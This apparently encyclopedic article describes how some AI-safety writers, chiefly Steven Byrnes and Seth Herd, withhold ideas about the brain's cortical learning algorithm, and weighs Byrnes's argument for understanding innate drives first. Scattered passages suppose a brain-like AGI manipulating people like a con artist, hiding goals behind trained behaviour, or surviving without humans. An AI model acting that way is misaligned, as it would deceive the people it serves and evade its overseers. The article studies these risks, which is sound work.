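# Publication restraint on the cortical learning algorithm among safety-minded neuroscience writers

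## The brain's learning and drive systems, and why some knowledge of them is feared

Some writers who study the brain for AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, withhold some of their ideas. They publish freely on innate drives, the inborn circuits that make food pleasant and pain unpleasant, but not on their conjectures about the cortical learning algorithm. This algorithm is the set of rules, still unknown, by which the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, builds knowledge and skills from experience. Withholding such conjectures is a form of publication restraint, an author's voluntary decision not to publish an idea because others could use it to do harm. By far the best-documented case is Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, and the practice is hard to understand without his picture of the brain.

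### Learning from scratch

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch. His *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) defines such a part as one that at first emits signals that help the animal no more often than chance would, and that becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime.

Byrnes hypothesizes that the cortex starts out much like an untrained artificial neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers typically start by setting the weights at random, so if the network is given a photograph, its output is noise. Training then adjusts the weights a little at a time, and after enough examples the outputs become good.

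The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is weaker than the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. Even an untrained network has a wiring plan and a rule for changing its weights, and it will learn some kinds of pattern more readily than others. The genome gives the cortex counterparts to all of these, possibly very elaborate ones, but it does not supply the content. Learning from scratch also doesn't have to mean learning about the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird that is born able to recognize good song but has to learn by trial and error how to produce it. Most people would call the resulting song instinctive.

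Byrnes estimates that more than 90 percent of the human brain, by volume, learns from scratch. The cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure that helps choose actions, make up about 80 percent of the brain, and the cerebellum, at the back of the head, makes up roughly another 10. The main exceptions are the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which are active and useful from birth. They can also change with experience, but more narrowly. For instance, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins. Byrnes compares this circuit to a counter in a computer program, with perhaps a single adjustable number, whereas the cortex has billions or trillions.

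Some of the evidence comes from newborns. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, which argues that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. But experiments on infants are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, and by three months a baby has had about four million waking seconds to learn.

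There is also anatomical evidence. The cerebellum holds about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in a great many combinations. Byrnes thinks the fine detail of that mixing is random, partly because a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify it. If he is right, the cells downstream must learn which combinations matter before they can do anything useful with them. His direct experimental evidence for the randomness comes from fruit flies, though, and he is unsure about vertebrates.

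Byrnes's own experience persuades him more than either of these. For years he has assumed learning from scratch while trying to explain one fact about the brain after another, and the explanations have kept working well. That is a fair reason for him to continue, but a weaker one for somebody who hasn't tried this. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the hypothesis, since they hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialized modules. Researchers who think of the cortex as a network already trained by evolution would probably reject it too. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter, since O'Reilly has endorsed a cortex that learns from scratch. He finds it hard to say where the field stands, because few neuroscientists pose the question in these terms.

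### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) calls the two sides of this division the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem consists of the parts of the brain that start out useless and learn within a lifetime, mainly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem consists of the parts that evolution wired for specific jobs, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It sends reward and other signals to the Learning Subsystem.

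The brain processes visual input twice, once in each system. The visual cortex, which is part of the Learning Subsystem, receives unlabeled input and gradually builds a catalogue of the patterns in it, then of patterns among those patterns, until it can predict much of what comes next. The entries depend on what the particular animal happens to see, so nobody could have listed them beforehand.

The superior colliculus, a visual area at the top of the brainstem, belongs to the Steering Subsystem. To a mouse, a dark shape growing larger overhead usually means a bird of prey. *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* describes a laboratory test that Yilmaz and Meister based on this, in which a dark disk expands rapidly on a gray background and the mouse runs or freezes. The reaction can come within 250 milliseconds. *The neural circuits of innate fear*, a 2016 review,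 suggests that this speed reflects little central processing and possibly direct visual input to the brainstem's defense systems. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, traced the two reactions to two groups of neurons in the superior colliculus, each with its own pathway.

Byrnes argues that the brain needs a second, inborn visual system to trigger running away from expanding dark blobs, even though the visual cortex is much more powerful. Some group of cortical neurons may well come to represent such blobs, but which neurons do so depends on learning, so the genome cannot connect them in advance to the circuit for running away.

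The anatomy does not divide as neatly as Byrnes's two-subsystem picture. *The Mouse Superior Colliculus*, a 2018 review, describes pathways for the freezing response that run from the colliculus to the amygdala, which Byrnes places largely in the Learning Subsystem. It also reports that signals from the visual cortex to the colliculus are enough to make a mouse stop moving when a light flashes. Neither finding refutes Byrnes, because a pathway can pass through a region that did not originate the reaction, an adult mouse has had time to learn, and he expects minor exceptions. Still, his picture is best read as a claim about where inborn behavior starts, since the two subsystems constantly exchange signals.

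In a sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk, a researcher calls the theory "far from validated in its details" but cites one result in its favor. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is roughly what one would expect if those regions had evolved many special-purpose circuits while the cortex relied on a more general learning procedure.

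### Innate drives as a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and actions that led to a high score become more likely. The reward function calculates the score, so it shapes what the system learns to pursue. The same learning algorithm can produce a strong chess player or a strong Go player, depending on the reward and the data it receives.

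An innate drive plays this part in the brain. It is a genetically specified circuit that makes some things rewarding or aversive. When an animal is short of food, for example, circuits in the Steering Subsystem produce the sensation of hunger and begin to reward the cortex for whatever gets the animal fed. The cortex then works out where food is and how to reach it. Byrnes uses the same idea to explain how two broadly similar cortices can lead such different lives: a squirrel's brainstem might send a reward for burying nuts in the fall, a human's for gaining social status. (He admits that this is oversimplified.)

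A drive is different from a goal that someone could state, such as getting out of debt. Nobody is born with a circuit for that goal, which grows out of innate drives and a great deal of learned knowledge about money, embarrassment and so on. Byrnes's *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* argues that all human desires, including compassion and the wish for justice, come directly or indirectly from the reward function. One of his reasons is an analogy with MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement. If its reward function always returned zero, it would keep making random moves forever, and no amount of learning would give it a goal to pursue. Another reason is that researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells in rodents that orchestrate aggression, and others that orchestrate parenting and sociability. Byrnes expects the same of humans. This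 is still an extrapolation, and a much larger one for the wish for justice than for hunger.

The brain's reward signals also resemble a programmer's reward function less than the shared name suggests. A standard reinforcement learning program receives a single score, while a brain's signals are far more varied. According to Asterisk, even the fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartment of the fly's learning center.

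### One algorithm, or many?

The adult cortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. According to the hypothesis of cortical uniformity, all its parts run a roughly similar algorithm and end up doing different jobs because they receive different inputs and training signals. This is easier to believe now that a single artificial network design, the transformer, can learn to produce text, images, music or commands for a robot.

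Neuroscientists dispute the hypothesis of cortical uniformity. The number of layers in the cortex varies from three to six or more, the shapes of the neurons vary too, and one 2016 study distinguished 180 areas. Byrnes acknowledges these differences but regards them as different settings of one algorithm. He points out that three-layered cortex changes gradually into six-layered cortex, which would be strange if the two ran unrelated algorithms. He also argues that uniformity makes sense only if the cortex learns from scratch, because otherwise nothing would explain how parts that start alike end up so different. Anyone who believes in inborn cortical modules therefore has a reason to reject uniformity too, so the disputes over uniformity and learning from scratch are hard to separate.

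Whether the cortex uses one learning algorithm throughout matters a good deal to anyone worried about disclosure. Byrnes thinks a researcher with a really good working understanding of one small area of cortex would be well on the way to understanding all the others. If the cortex instead runs dozens of unrelated algorithms, a single leaked insight would reveal much less.

### Three terms from AI safety

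Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and thinks on the same principles as the human brain. Byrnes first published a series of posts about it in early 2022. The term does not cover the large language models behind today's chatbots, which engineers train differently. Byrnes doubts that such models will lead to general intelligence. According to Asterisk, if he is wrong about that, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

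An information hazard is a risk from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues ways that knowledge can cause harm or help someone cause it. He wrote that the best response to such a hazard is in many cases to ignore it, and he did not mean the paper as a general argument for secrecy.

Differential progress means speeding up protective knowledge relative to dangerous knowledge, so that the protective knowledge arrives first. The idea goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which proposed "differential technological development" because nobody can reliably ban a lucrative technology, but people may be able to influence the order in which technologies appear. *Differential progress*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, treats the newer term as extending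 the idea from technology to progress of any kind. The principle does not determine which knowledge is protective and which is dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, because it could help with other dangers.

### Why the cortex and not hunger

If someone published a correct account of the cortical algorithm, a reader with enough computing power would have the part of a brain-like AGI that understands and plans, and could attach any reward function to it, such as one that scores a bank balance. The account might be short, because a learning algorithm is usually far simpler than the things it learns. Bostrom calls this an "idea hazard", in which a general idea creates a risk even without a detailed specification, and he lists neuroscience among the fields from which AI pioneers may benefit. An account of the hunger circuits would help the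 same reader much less, since a machine can be capable without being hungry. The same seems true of compassion. Byrnes observes that high-functioning sociopaths lack some of the usual social instincts and can still master science and carry out elaborate plans, so a developer could reach general intelligence without knowing how compassion works. But a developer who wanted the machine to care about people would badly want to know. This contrast underlies both Byrnes's decision to withhold his ideas about the cortex and the case for understanding the drives first. Byrnes writes that the details of the learning algorithms are "very helpful for making AI powerful, but minimally helpful for making it safe", and he wishes everyone would stop trying to work them out until safety research is much further along.

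## What is withheld and what is published

### The 2020 exchange

In 2020 Byrnes, who was then writing about AI safety in his spare time, posted an overview of how he thought the brain computes. One reader who liked it a great deal left a long comment with technical questions and ended by asking whether Byrnes had considered leaving parts of his research unpublished. The reader felt slightly nervous at every new post, because safety research and AI capabilities seemed to be in something of a race. If Byrnes worked out how the brain computes and published the result, he might make AGI arrive sooner.

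Byrnes answered that he had thought about it. He had some ideas about "the gory details of the neocortical algorithm" that he had not seen in the literature. (The neocortex is the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex.) He didn't know whether the ideas were correct or new, but he didn't plan to post them or much care to pursue them, for the reasons the reader had given. He had once sent a draft to a couple of people before posting it, out of caution, and neither saw a problem. He said he would welcome a review board for his riskier posts if anybody wanted to set one up.

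He also found the subject embarrassing. It felt arrogant even to consider that his free-time blog posts, which he called poorly researched, could move a field forward. He put his own contribution to reverse-engineering the cortex at "epsilon", meaning a negligible amount. Until then he had taken some comfort in the silence of others on the matter, but he recognized that this was weak evidence, since people might have thought it wasn't their place to raise it.

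Byrnes withheld only a fairly narrow part of his thinking. In the same discussion he freely explained how he thought the brain assigns credit for a success among its ideas. On his account, the cortex holds many small models of the world, each with a prediction of reward. The predictions of all the active models rise when things go better than expected and fall when they go worse. He guessed that the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, handle these updates. A chess player whose six-move plan works out can therefore credit the whole plan at once, without learning the value of each move separately. Byrnes also suggested that the cortex settles on an interpretation by something like belief propagation, a known method that repeatedly updates the probabilities of linked hypotheses based on one another.

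Byrnes was willing to publish a general sketch of how the cortex learns, which drew heavily on other people's published ideas, but not particulars that he thought might be his own. In another comment thread from his spare-time years, he gave the example of what the neurons in layer 2 of the cortex calculate, and how. He had opinions about that but wouldn't blog about them, "on the off chance that I'm actually right". He thought big-picture writing was more likely to do good, though he worried that if everyone came to know that a certain path would soon lead to AGI, teams around the world might race down it and forget about safety.

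Nobody but Byrnes can check how good the withheld ideas are. The evidence that they exist is his word, and he says they may be wrong. He is probably holding something back, since he gains little by claiming to, but whether it would help an AI developer is unknown.

### Four kinds of restraint

Byrnes's reply conflates not publishing an idea, not investigating it, writing about it vaguely, and asking someone to review it first.

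By 2023 he was also withholding ideas that went beyond the details of the cortex. His *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) argues that AI could be catastrophic even if large language models never lead to AI that transforms the world. He believes they won't, but he declines to defend that belief. He explains in a footnote that if his ideas about the requirements for powerful AI are wrong, it is just as well that he doesn't spread them, and if they are right, spreading them could bring dangerous AI marginally closer. He grants that spreading them would also have benefits, but thinks the downsides mostly outweigh them. In June 2026 he added a note saying that he basically stood by the post, though he regretted the word "plateau".

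He applies the same rule to colleagues. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023) describes conversations in which a fellow safety researcher asks how he thinks AGI will work and assures him that the answer would help with safety. He still refuses, and thinks the researcher should wait until somebody publishes the answer or plan for each possible answer. He could tell the person in confidence, but he may not know them well, or they may intend to publish their work, and he finds secrets messy and would rather not burden people with them.

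Not investigating an idea goes further than withholding it, because there is then nothing to leak. Someone once asked Byrnes whether he had tried O'Reilly's brain-modeling software, which is free online. He hadn't had time, and he also didn't want to join the effort to reverse-engineer the neocortex until there was a better plan for what to do if it succeeded. He thought people could turn a complete neocortex simulator into a superhuman system within years, with only sketchy methods for controlling it. He kept reading papers about the cortex to make sure he wasn't badly misunderstanding it, but he spent most of his limited free time on reward signals.

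This kind of restraint is hard to distinguish from an ordinary choice of topic. Byrnes's *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* (2025), a list of projects he would like other people to take on, originally included reverse-engineering the superior colliculus, the brainstem's visual area. He deleted the item in September 2026, explaining that the parts he doesn't yet understand wouldn't help AGI safety. He did not call them a hazard. He had also mostly stopped doing neuroscience during 2025 because he wanted to apply what he already knew to the problem of giving an AI good motives.

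A vague writer publishes a conclusion without the reasons or the specifics. Byrnes does this with language models and generally tells readers that he is doing it. In June 2026 he wrote that he had never published a full case against language models becoming a proper superintelligence and was not planning to, though he had written about parts of it in various places. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), for instance, he says that language models struggle more the further a task is from anything in their training data. In the discussion below the interview, he argues that a model trained repeatedly on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes and eventually get dumber. Readers can see parts of his argument but cannot tell how much is missing.

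One commenter in the June 2026 discussion was even vaguer, suspecting that AGI would require a breakthrough in either "flobination" or "grinkling", invented words for whatever the commenter thinks current AI lacks.

An author who asks for review is still deciding whether to withhold anything. In the one instance Byrnes mentioned in 2020, the reviewers did not object. The value of review depends on how well the reviewers can recognize a dangerous idea, and it has the small drawback that a couple more people learn the idea.

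Byrnes decides for himself what to withhold, and he could change his mind at any time. His decision binds no one else, unlike government classification, where officials decide what stays secret and the law can punish people who reveal it.

Byrnes doesn't want anyone to use his ideas yet, whereas a company with a trade secret wants to use the knowledge itself and keep it from rivals. But he still thinks AI researchers can learn from how companies handle secrets. In a 2023 post on language models, he appeals to researchers not to disclose ideas that could lead to transformative AI, and to their managers not to base pay, hiring and promotion on open publications. He notes that companies in almost every other industry publish far less, and gives the rocket maker SpaceX as an example. He would also be pleased if the AI lab DeepMind discovered a key ingredient of AGI and hid it from competitors,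 even for commercial reasons, because DeepMind could then go slower and spend longer on safety.

Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly tell its maker privately, then publish once the maker has had time to fix it. The secrecy is temporary because the fix removes most of the danger. The cortex has no maker to notify, and no fix would make a correct account of its algorithm harmless. Byrnes is waiting to publish until safety research is much further along, and nobody can say when that will be.

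### What Byrnes publishes about drives

Byrnes has written at length about innate drives. His largest project has been to explain human social instincts, the inborn reactions behind compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness. He published a sketch of an answer in 2024 and described the work in *My AGI safety research* (2024), a review of his year.

This is a harder version of the problem with the mouse and the dark shape. Suppose Jun tells someone, "Xiu thinks you're cute." That person's Steering Subsystem has to respond quite differently than it would if the admirer were Fang, although both pieces of news consist of much the same kinds of unlabeled data. Byrnes calls connecting a learned concept to the right inborn reaction a symbol grounding problem.

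His solution involves "transient empathetic simulations", when one person's brain briefly simulates what another person is feeling. An inborn circuit might respond to such a moment without any information about who the other person is. For years he couldn't get beyond this general idea, partly because he had no example of a social instinct that would work this way and also fit everyday experience and evolution. In late 2023 he guessed at one, a drive to feel liked or admired. He spent the early months of 2024 working out how social status works, and most of the rest of the year on how neurons could implement the drive, trying many ideas that failed. The resulting sketch also covers compassion and spite, which to his surprise turned out to have related mechanisms in his theory.

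He continued publishing in 2025, with posts on social drives that divided the reward from the compassion and spite circuit into four components, each with different consequences in daily life. He ended the year with a starter pack on reward function design, which includes a glossary of terms he had invented or begun using that year.

He writes that the answer would ideally be "legible pseudocode", a human-readable outline of a program, together with an account of how neurons carry it out. He withholds this level of detail about the cortex, and he hasn't reached it for the drives. He says many parts of the sketch are hazy, and nobody has yet measured most of the hundreds of tiny cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

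Byrnes also tries to get other people to work on drives. His to-do list includes finding a circuit that would explain human anger, including why an angry person feels so strongly that the other person should know about it. The list also includes the question of why people want to vent, and he suggests searching a recent comparison of human and mouse hypothalamus cells for differences related to social behavior. In 2025, after hearing that some people couldn't or wouldn't cite blog posts, he turned his 15-post introduction to brain-like AGI safety into a 200-page document and put it on a preprint server.

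Byrnes is this open about his theory of compassion because he expects it to be useful only if it reaches researchers he can't yet identify. In the scenario he is preparing for, researchers are building brain-like AGI, and their source code has a slot labeled "reward function". At first they put in whatever produces impressive results. When the program misbehaves, they turn it off, change something and try again. Byrnes expects this to stop working eventually, and the failures to become catastrophic as the AI becomes more capable. If the researchers realize this in time, they may search the literature for a better reward function, and he wants them to find one there.

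This route works only if the developers notice the problem before it is too late and look for an answer, and if somebody has already written down one that works. At the end of 2025, Byrnes had two general plans for such an answer, but he thought both had severe problems that might or might not be solvable.

### Who else withholds

Byrnes and Seth Herd are the only two named writers documented as withholding ideas about how the brain thinks or learns for fear of speeding up AGI. Herd is a colleague of Byrnes, and the Astera Institute supports his research too. Unlike Byrnes, he is a neuroscientist by training. He spent 23 years in O'Reilly's lab, where he worked on models of attention, decision-making and complex thought.

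While there, Herd developed a theory of how a brain whose neurons all work at once can produce one thought after another. The neurons that represent a thought become fatigued from firing, which allows others to take over. Which ones take over depends on the whole pattern of activity in the previous thought, so each thought tends to lead to a related one. Herd at first left the theory unpublished because it was too vague and didn't fit the lab's funding. Later he decided not to publish it at all, to avoid speeding progress toward AGI. Because he already had ordinary reasons not to publish, it is hard to say how much difference this decision made. He kept publishing on related questions, including in a 2013 paper on how several brain systems together select the next thought.

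In 2026 Herd publicly outlined the theory. He no longer thinks it could speed up AI development, because language models have overtaken brain-like approaches. He estimates a 50 to 90 percent chance that the first AI able to take control from humanity will be an extended language model. Byrnes thinks it will be a different kind of AI, closer to the brain. Each man's policy on brain theories makes sense given his own forecast, and if Byrnes came to agree with Herd's forecast, he would have much less reason to stay silent about the cortex.

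Herd and Byrnes differ more in what they publish about language models. Herd openly lists what he thinks these models lack compared with people: lasting memory, the ability to plan and manage their own thinking, and a sense of when they are uncertain or mistaken. He also writes about how developers might add these abilities. He wants to help safety researchers prepare for the AI that companies are actually going to build, but he knows that a developer could read the same list as a set of suggestions. He expects that models better at catching their own errors would be both more capable and more useful for safety research. He hopes the benefit to safety research will be larger than the gain in capability, and admits that this will be tricky to aim for. Byrnes, who is just as worried about AGI, won't explain in full what he thinks language models are missing.

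A few anonymous or pseudonymous commenters behave more like Byrnes. Under his 2023 post on language models, one agreed that such models would not become AGI and, like him, preferred not to say too much about why. Another described one weakness of GPT-4, the leading model of the time, and thought that further details were "probably not best discussed in public". Their comments and the one about grinkling suggest that holding back is a somewhat wider habit among people worried about AI, but all three commenters withheld ideas about AI in general, and none mentioned a background in neuroscience.

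Two other researchers who know the brain well have written openly about it, but we can't infer much about withholding from either. Adam Marblestone, who wrote the sympathetic essay on Byrnes's theory in Asterisk, has been interested since 2016 in the idea that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals for different parts of the cortex. Byrnes publishes on that side of the subject too, so we can't tell from Marblestone's openness about it what he would do with a new idea about the cortical algorithm. Beren Millidge, who has worked on both machine learning and theories of the brain, has written that machine learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex", so he may think there is little left to withhold.

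## The argument for understanding drives before the cortex

In a 2023 essay, Byrnes explained why he wants neuroscientists to understand the drives before they understand the cortex. The essay is about connectomics, the technology for producing a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which in a brain or a piece of one. He favors it because he thinks such maps would reveal much more about drives than about the cortical algorithm. His reasons for caring about the order come down to four premises:

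1. Whoever has the cortical algorithm can build powerful AI with almost any reward function.
2. Humane motives do not come with the algorithm, so somebody has to know how to specify them.
3. Research now runs in the wrong order, because nearly all the researchers who think in terms of algorithms study the learning side of the brain.
4. It is better for the algorithm to arrive later, because that leaves more time for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to want what their makers intend.

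### Premise 1: the algorithm gives its owner powerful AI

Byrnes expects people to start building superhuman AGI almost as soon as they understand how the brain learns. He defends this at more length in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he calls the cortex the "secret sauce" of human intelligence. About eight billion people share basically one brain design. The instructions for it fit in a small genome, and not much evolution separates it from a chimpanzee's. Yet people used it to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savanna.

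Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple learning algorithm can do all this and that nobody has found it yet. Neuroscientists have published dozens of theories about what the six or so layers of the cortex do, but the theories contradict one another and the simulations are toy models. Someone with a correct and complete theory could write a program that does what a cortex does, including founding a company. He guesses that such a program could learn from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card. The program's owner would also choose its reward.

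There may be no secret left to find, though. A critic in the comments on that post deferred to Millidge's view that machine learning has already solved much of the cortex. The critic added that several newer language model designs perform about as well as the transformer, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Marblestone holds a milder version of this view. He writes in Asterisk that modern AI has substantially mastered two of its three main ingredients, network architecture and the learning rule, but that the third, the training signals, is badly underexplored.

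Millidge's own *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) gives rough numbers for the comparison. The human brain's two main language areas take up about 6 percent of the cortex, or by his estimate 400 to 700 million neurons. At 1,000 connections per neuron, that is equivalent to 400 to 700 billion parameters. PaLM, one of the largest language models of the time, had 540 billion, and Millidge thought such models were within a factor of ten or so of human performance at language. He saw no fundamental obstacle to scaling up the rest.

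But he also called the way the brain assigns credit a huge open question. Artificial networks use backpropagation, which traces an error back through the network and calculates how much each weight contributed to it. Millidge doubts that the brain does this, because a neuron has access only to local information. Antikythera's *7 Ourselves*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, presents a resemblance as more likely, because researchers have devised versions of backpropagation that a brain could plausibly carry out and there is some evidence of similar rules in real brains.

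Millidge's figures on data also suggest that machine learning is missing something. Someone who read nonstop for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words, far fewer than even the language models of 2022 trained on. He thinks the brain probably learns more from each example. So researchers may have found the cortex's general principles, such as learning by prediction. They may still lack the particular rule that lets people learn so much from so little, and Byrnes's silence matters only if there is such a rule.

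Readers may also fairly ask why nobody has found the algorithm, given the money at stake. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs are rare in lucrative technologies, but points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. His example shows that a valuable answer can take well over a century to find, but it now also suggests that AI might find the cortical algorithm, or something as good, before any neuroscientist does.

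One reader who had worked on models of the basal ganglia thought Byrnes was focusing on the wrong part of the brain. The cortex and the transformer seemed to this reader to do roughly the same kind of thing, building a huge predictive model of the world. Language models have nothing like the structures beneath the cortex, so perhaps AGI will be a language model with some extra parts. The reader admitted that this view could be a bias from having studied those structures. Byrnes had replied to a similar suggestion elsewhere in the discussion that he thinks the brain's other components are either useless to language models or familiar to their developers, who already know about feedback loops and learning from errors in predicted reward. If the reader is right, some of the dangerous knowledge is about structures outside the cortex, and Byrnes would have to reconsider what is safe to publish.

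Another reader pointed out that even a perfect copy of the algorithm would need training. A human brain takes 5 to 15 years of it, with a lot of adult help, before it can do much reasoning. In response, Byrnes changed his wording from what a correct simulation *would* do to what it *could* do. But he thinks some simulated environments and internet access would probably be enough training, since bright, energetic people teach themselves engineering from a library. As evidence that learners can go beyond their teachers, he cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created although no one had taught them a grammatical language. Those children had one another and ordinary human drives, however, so the example doesn't show how little a machine would need.

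### Premise 2: humane motives do not come with it

Byrnes traces human kindness to innate social drives, so developers who had only the learning algorithm might want it to feel compassion but not know how to make it do so.

Understanding the cortex before the drives would also spoil whole brain emulation, the running of a software copy of a particular person's brain. Byrnes likes the idea in principle, because a kind person should yield a kind copy. But if developers understood the cortex and not the circuits behind social instincts, the copy might be as clever as the original and lack whatever made the original safe. He suggests developers could perhaps run such a copy for a minute or so, before it became completely deranged, and ask it what felt wrong.

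Today's language models seem to be a counterexample. They are mostly polite and helpful, and nobody had to understand the hypothalamus to make them that way. In a 2026 interview with Byrnes, the host, who is also worried about AI, said that coding agents had made it easier for him to imagine an AI that does its task well and then waits for the next one.

Byrnes replies that language models get most of their ability from imitation. They learn to produce what a person would have written in the same context, so they pick up people's habits along with their knowledge. Brains don't learn from others this way. Someone who hears a baffling sentence is confused by it and doesn't start repeating it. A brain-like AGI would learn a great deal about people, but it could use that knowledge to manipulate them, as a con artist does.

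The strength of this reply depends on how developers would build the machine. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects them to mix a new method with imitation because that would produce useful results sooner. He was arguing about the speed of progress, but a machine that relied heavily on imitation might also absorb some human decency. Byrnes thinks the mixture would work badly, just as a person would understand less if something in her brain made her reflexively repeat whatever someone else said.

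Developers could instead reward the machine for pleasing people, much as companies already train language models partly on human ratings. IFP's *Mapping the brain for alignment*, a think-tank proposal, objects that such training shapes outward behavior but seems to leave internal drives and hidden goals unchanged. It gives the example of a sociopath who can pretend to be something better.

Human drives might not be good enough either. One commenter noted that people are not kind to microorganisms, and an AGI might come to regard people similarly. Kindness doesn't seem to depend on similarity, since dogs can be nice to humans and to goats, but a dog isn't vastly more powerful than a goat, so the example doesn't address the gap in power. Still, Byrnes's argument depends only on the weaker claim that good motives will not appear by themselves. That claim could be true even if copying human drives,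 his leading idea for where to get good motives, failed.

### Premise 3: research runs in the wrong order

Byrnes estimates that almost 100 percent of the best researchers with a knack for AI and algorithms work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They care about only the few small parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem that connect directly to the learning algorithms, such as the midbrain areas that release dopamine. They want to know how a reward signal changes what the brain has learned, while Byrnes mainly wants to know how the brain calculates the reward.

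He also thinks the cortex is the easier problem, because he regards it as roughly uniform, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of odd little circuits, each with its own job. Researchers who put equal effort into both would therefore still solve the cortex first.

Byrnes's estimate is an informed impression rather than a count, based on reading probably hundreds of papers that trace connections in the brain. Neuroscientists are certainly working on drives, and Asterisk describes two examples. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals reunite. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a circuit in the same region that combines an animal's internal state with social contact to control mating. Byrnes could accept all of this work, since his complaint is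 about which parts of the brain algorithm-minded people study. He also grants that data on hunger circuits are abundant, because they bear on obesity. Most other circuits have no disease to attract attention. IFP makes the compatible point that existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality.

However, if the drives are both harder to understand and more neglected than the cortex, it may not be possible to understand them first. The whole field would have to slow its work on the cortex for a very long time while a few people deciphered hundreds of circuits elsewhere in the brain. Byrnes can reply that nobody needs to understand all of these circuits. Developers have no use for the one that controls vomiting, for example, and he is mainly interested in those behind social instincts. An extra researcher probably also makes more difference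 in a neglected area than in a crowded one.

Moving effort toward drives is the least controversial part of his argument. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay by a self-described non-expert in neuroscience, allows that connectomics might do more good than harm if it doesn't involve reverse-engineering the learning algorithm. The writer cites Byrnes on this point.

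### Premise 4: later is better

The order of the two discoveries is one matter and the date of the cortical one is another. Byrnes considers three effects of a later date:

- **Alignment research gets more time.** He thinks this is very important, and it weighs strongly in favor of delay.
- **An unrelated kind of AI becomes more likely to reach AGI first.** This leaves him roughly neutral. He expects the other approaches to stall, and even if they didn't, he couldn't say which kind of AGI would be better.
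- **The rest of the world changes.** Chips will presumably get cheaper, unless a war destroys the factories in Taiwan. Geopolitics, commercial competition and computer security could each get better or worse, and every year brings some chance of an engineered plague. He sees no strong reason here to prefer an earlier or a later date.

Time for alignment research wins because it is the only one of these with a large effect in a clear direction.

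But more time helps only if someone uses it well. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that over 95 percent of the people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. He once opened an alignment research forum at random and scrolled past 20 posts before finding one that neither assumed this nor dealt with today's models. An extra decade of that research might do little for the safety of brain-like AGI. The value of delay then depends largely on a few people like him, so they have reason to recruit others as well as to keep quiet.

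Delay also gives the world time to make more and cheaper chips, which is a harder problem. Byrnes thinks a hostile AGI could more plausibly survive without humans if the world already had enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of it. But he estimates that each AGI would need one graphics card, so there may already be enough, in which case a few more years would add little to the danger.

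Greenblatt disputes the assumption that preparation must happen before the discovery. He expects weak and expensive versions of any new method to come first, probably in combination with language models. He thinks somebody would use a much larger cluster of chips to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He gives only about a 3 percent chance that a small team with modest computing power will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He notes that chess and Go programs took many years to go from the level of weak human players to that of the strongest. If he is right, researchers will be able to study early brain-like systems and fix their motives as they go.

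Byrnes thinks these early versions will exist but will seem unimportant. He expects people to ignore a new method until it does something that language models can't. By then, he thinks, it will need perhaps only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, which he expects to take two years or less. One reader objected that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful on its own. Another replied that people also developed the steam engine in steps, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might see nothing move until the last piece was in place.

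The value of the years before the discovery depends largely on who is right in this dispute. The record of past technologies supports Greenblatt. Byrnes relies on his own picture of how the brain works, part of which he won't publish. Greenblatt acknowledged this and said it would be fair enough if it kept Byrnes from arguing the point fully. But outsiders have less reason to believe the two-year figure because they can't see the full argument for it.

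### If language models get there first

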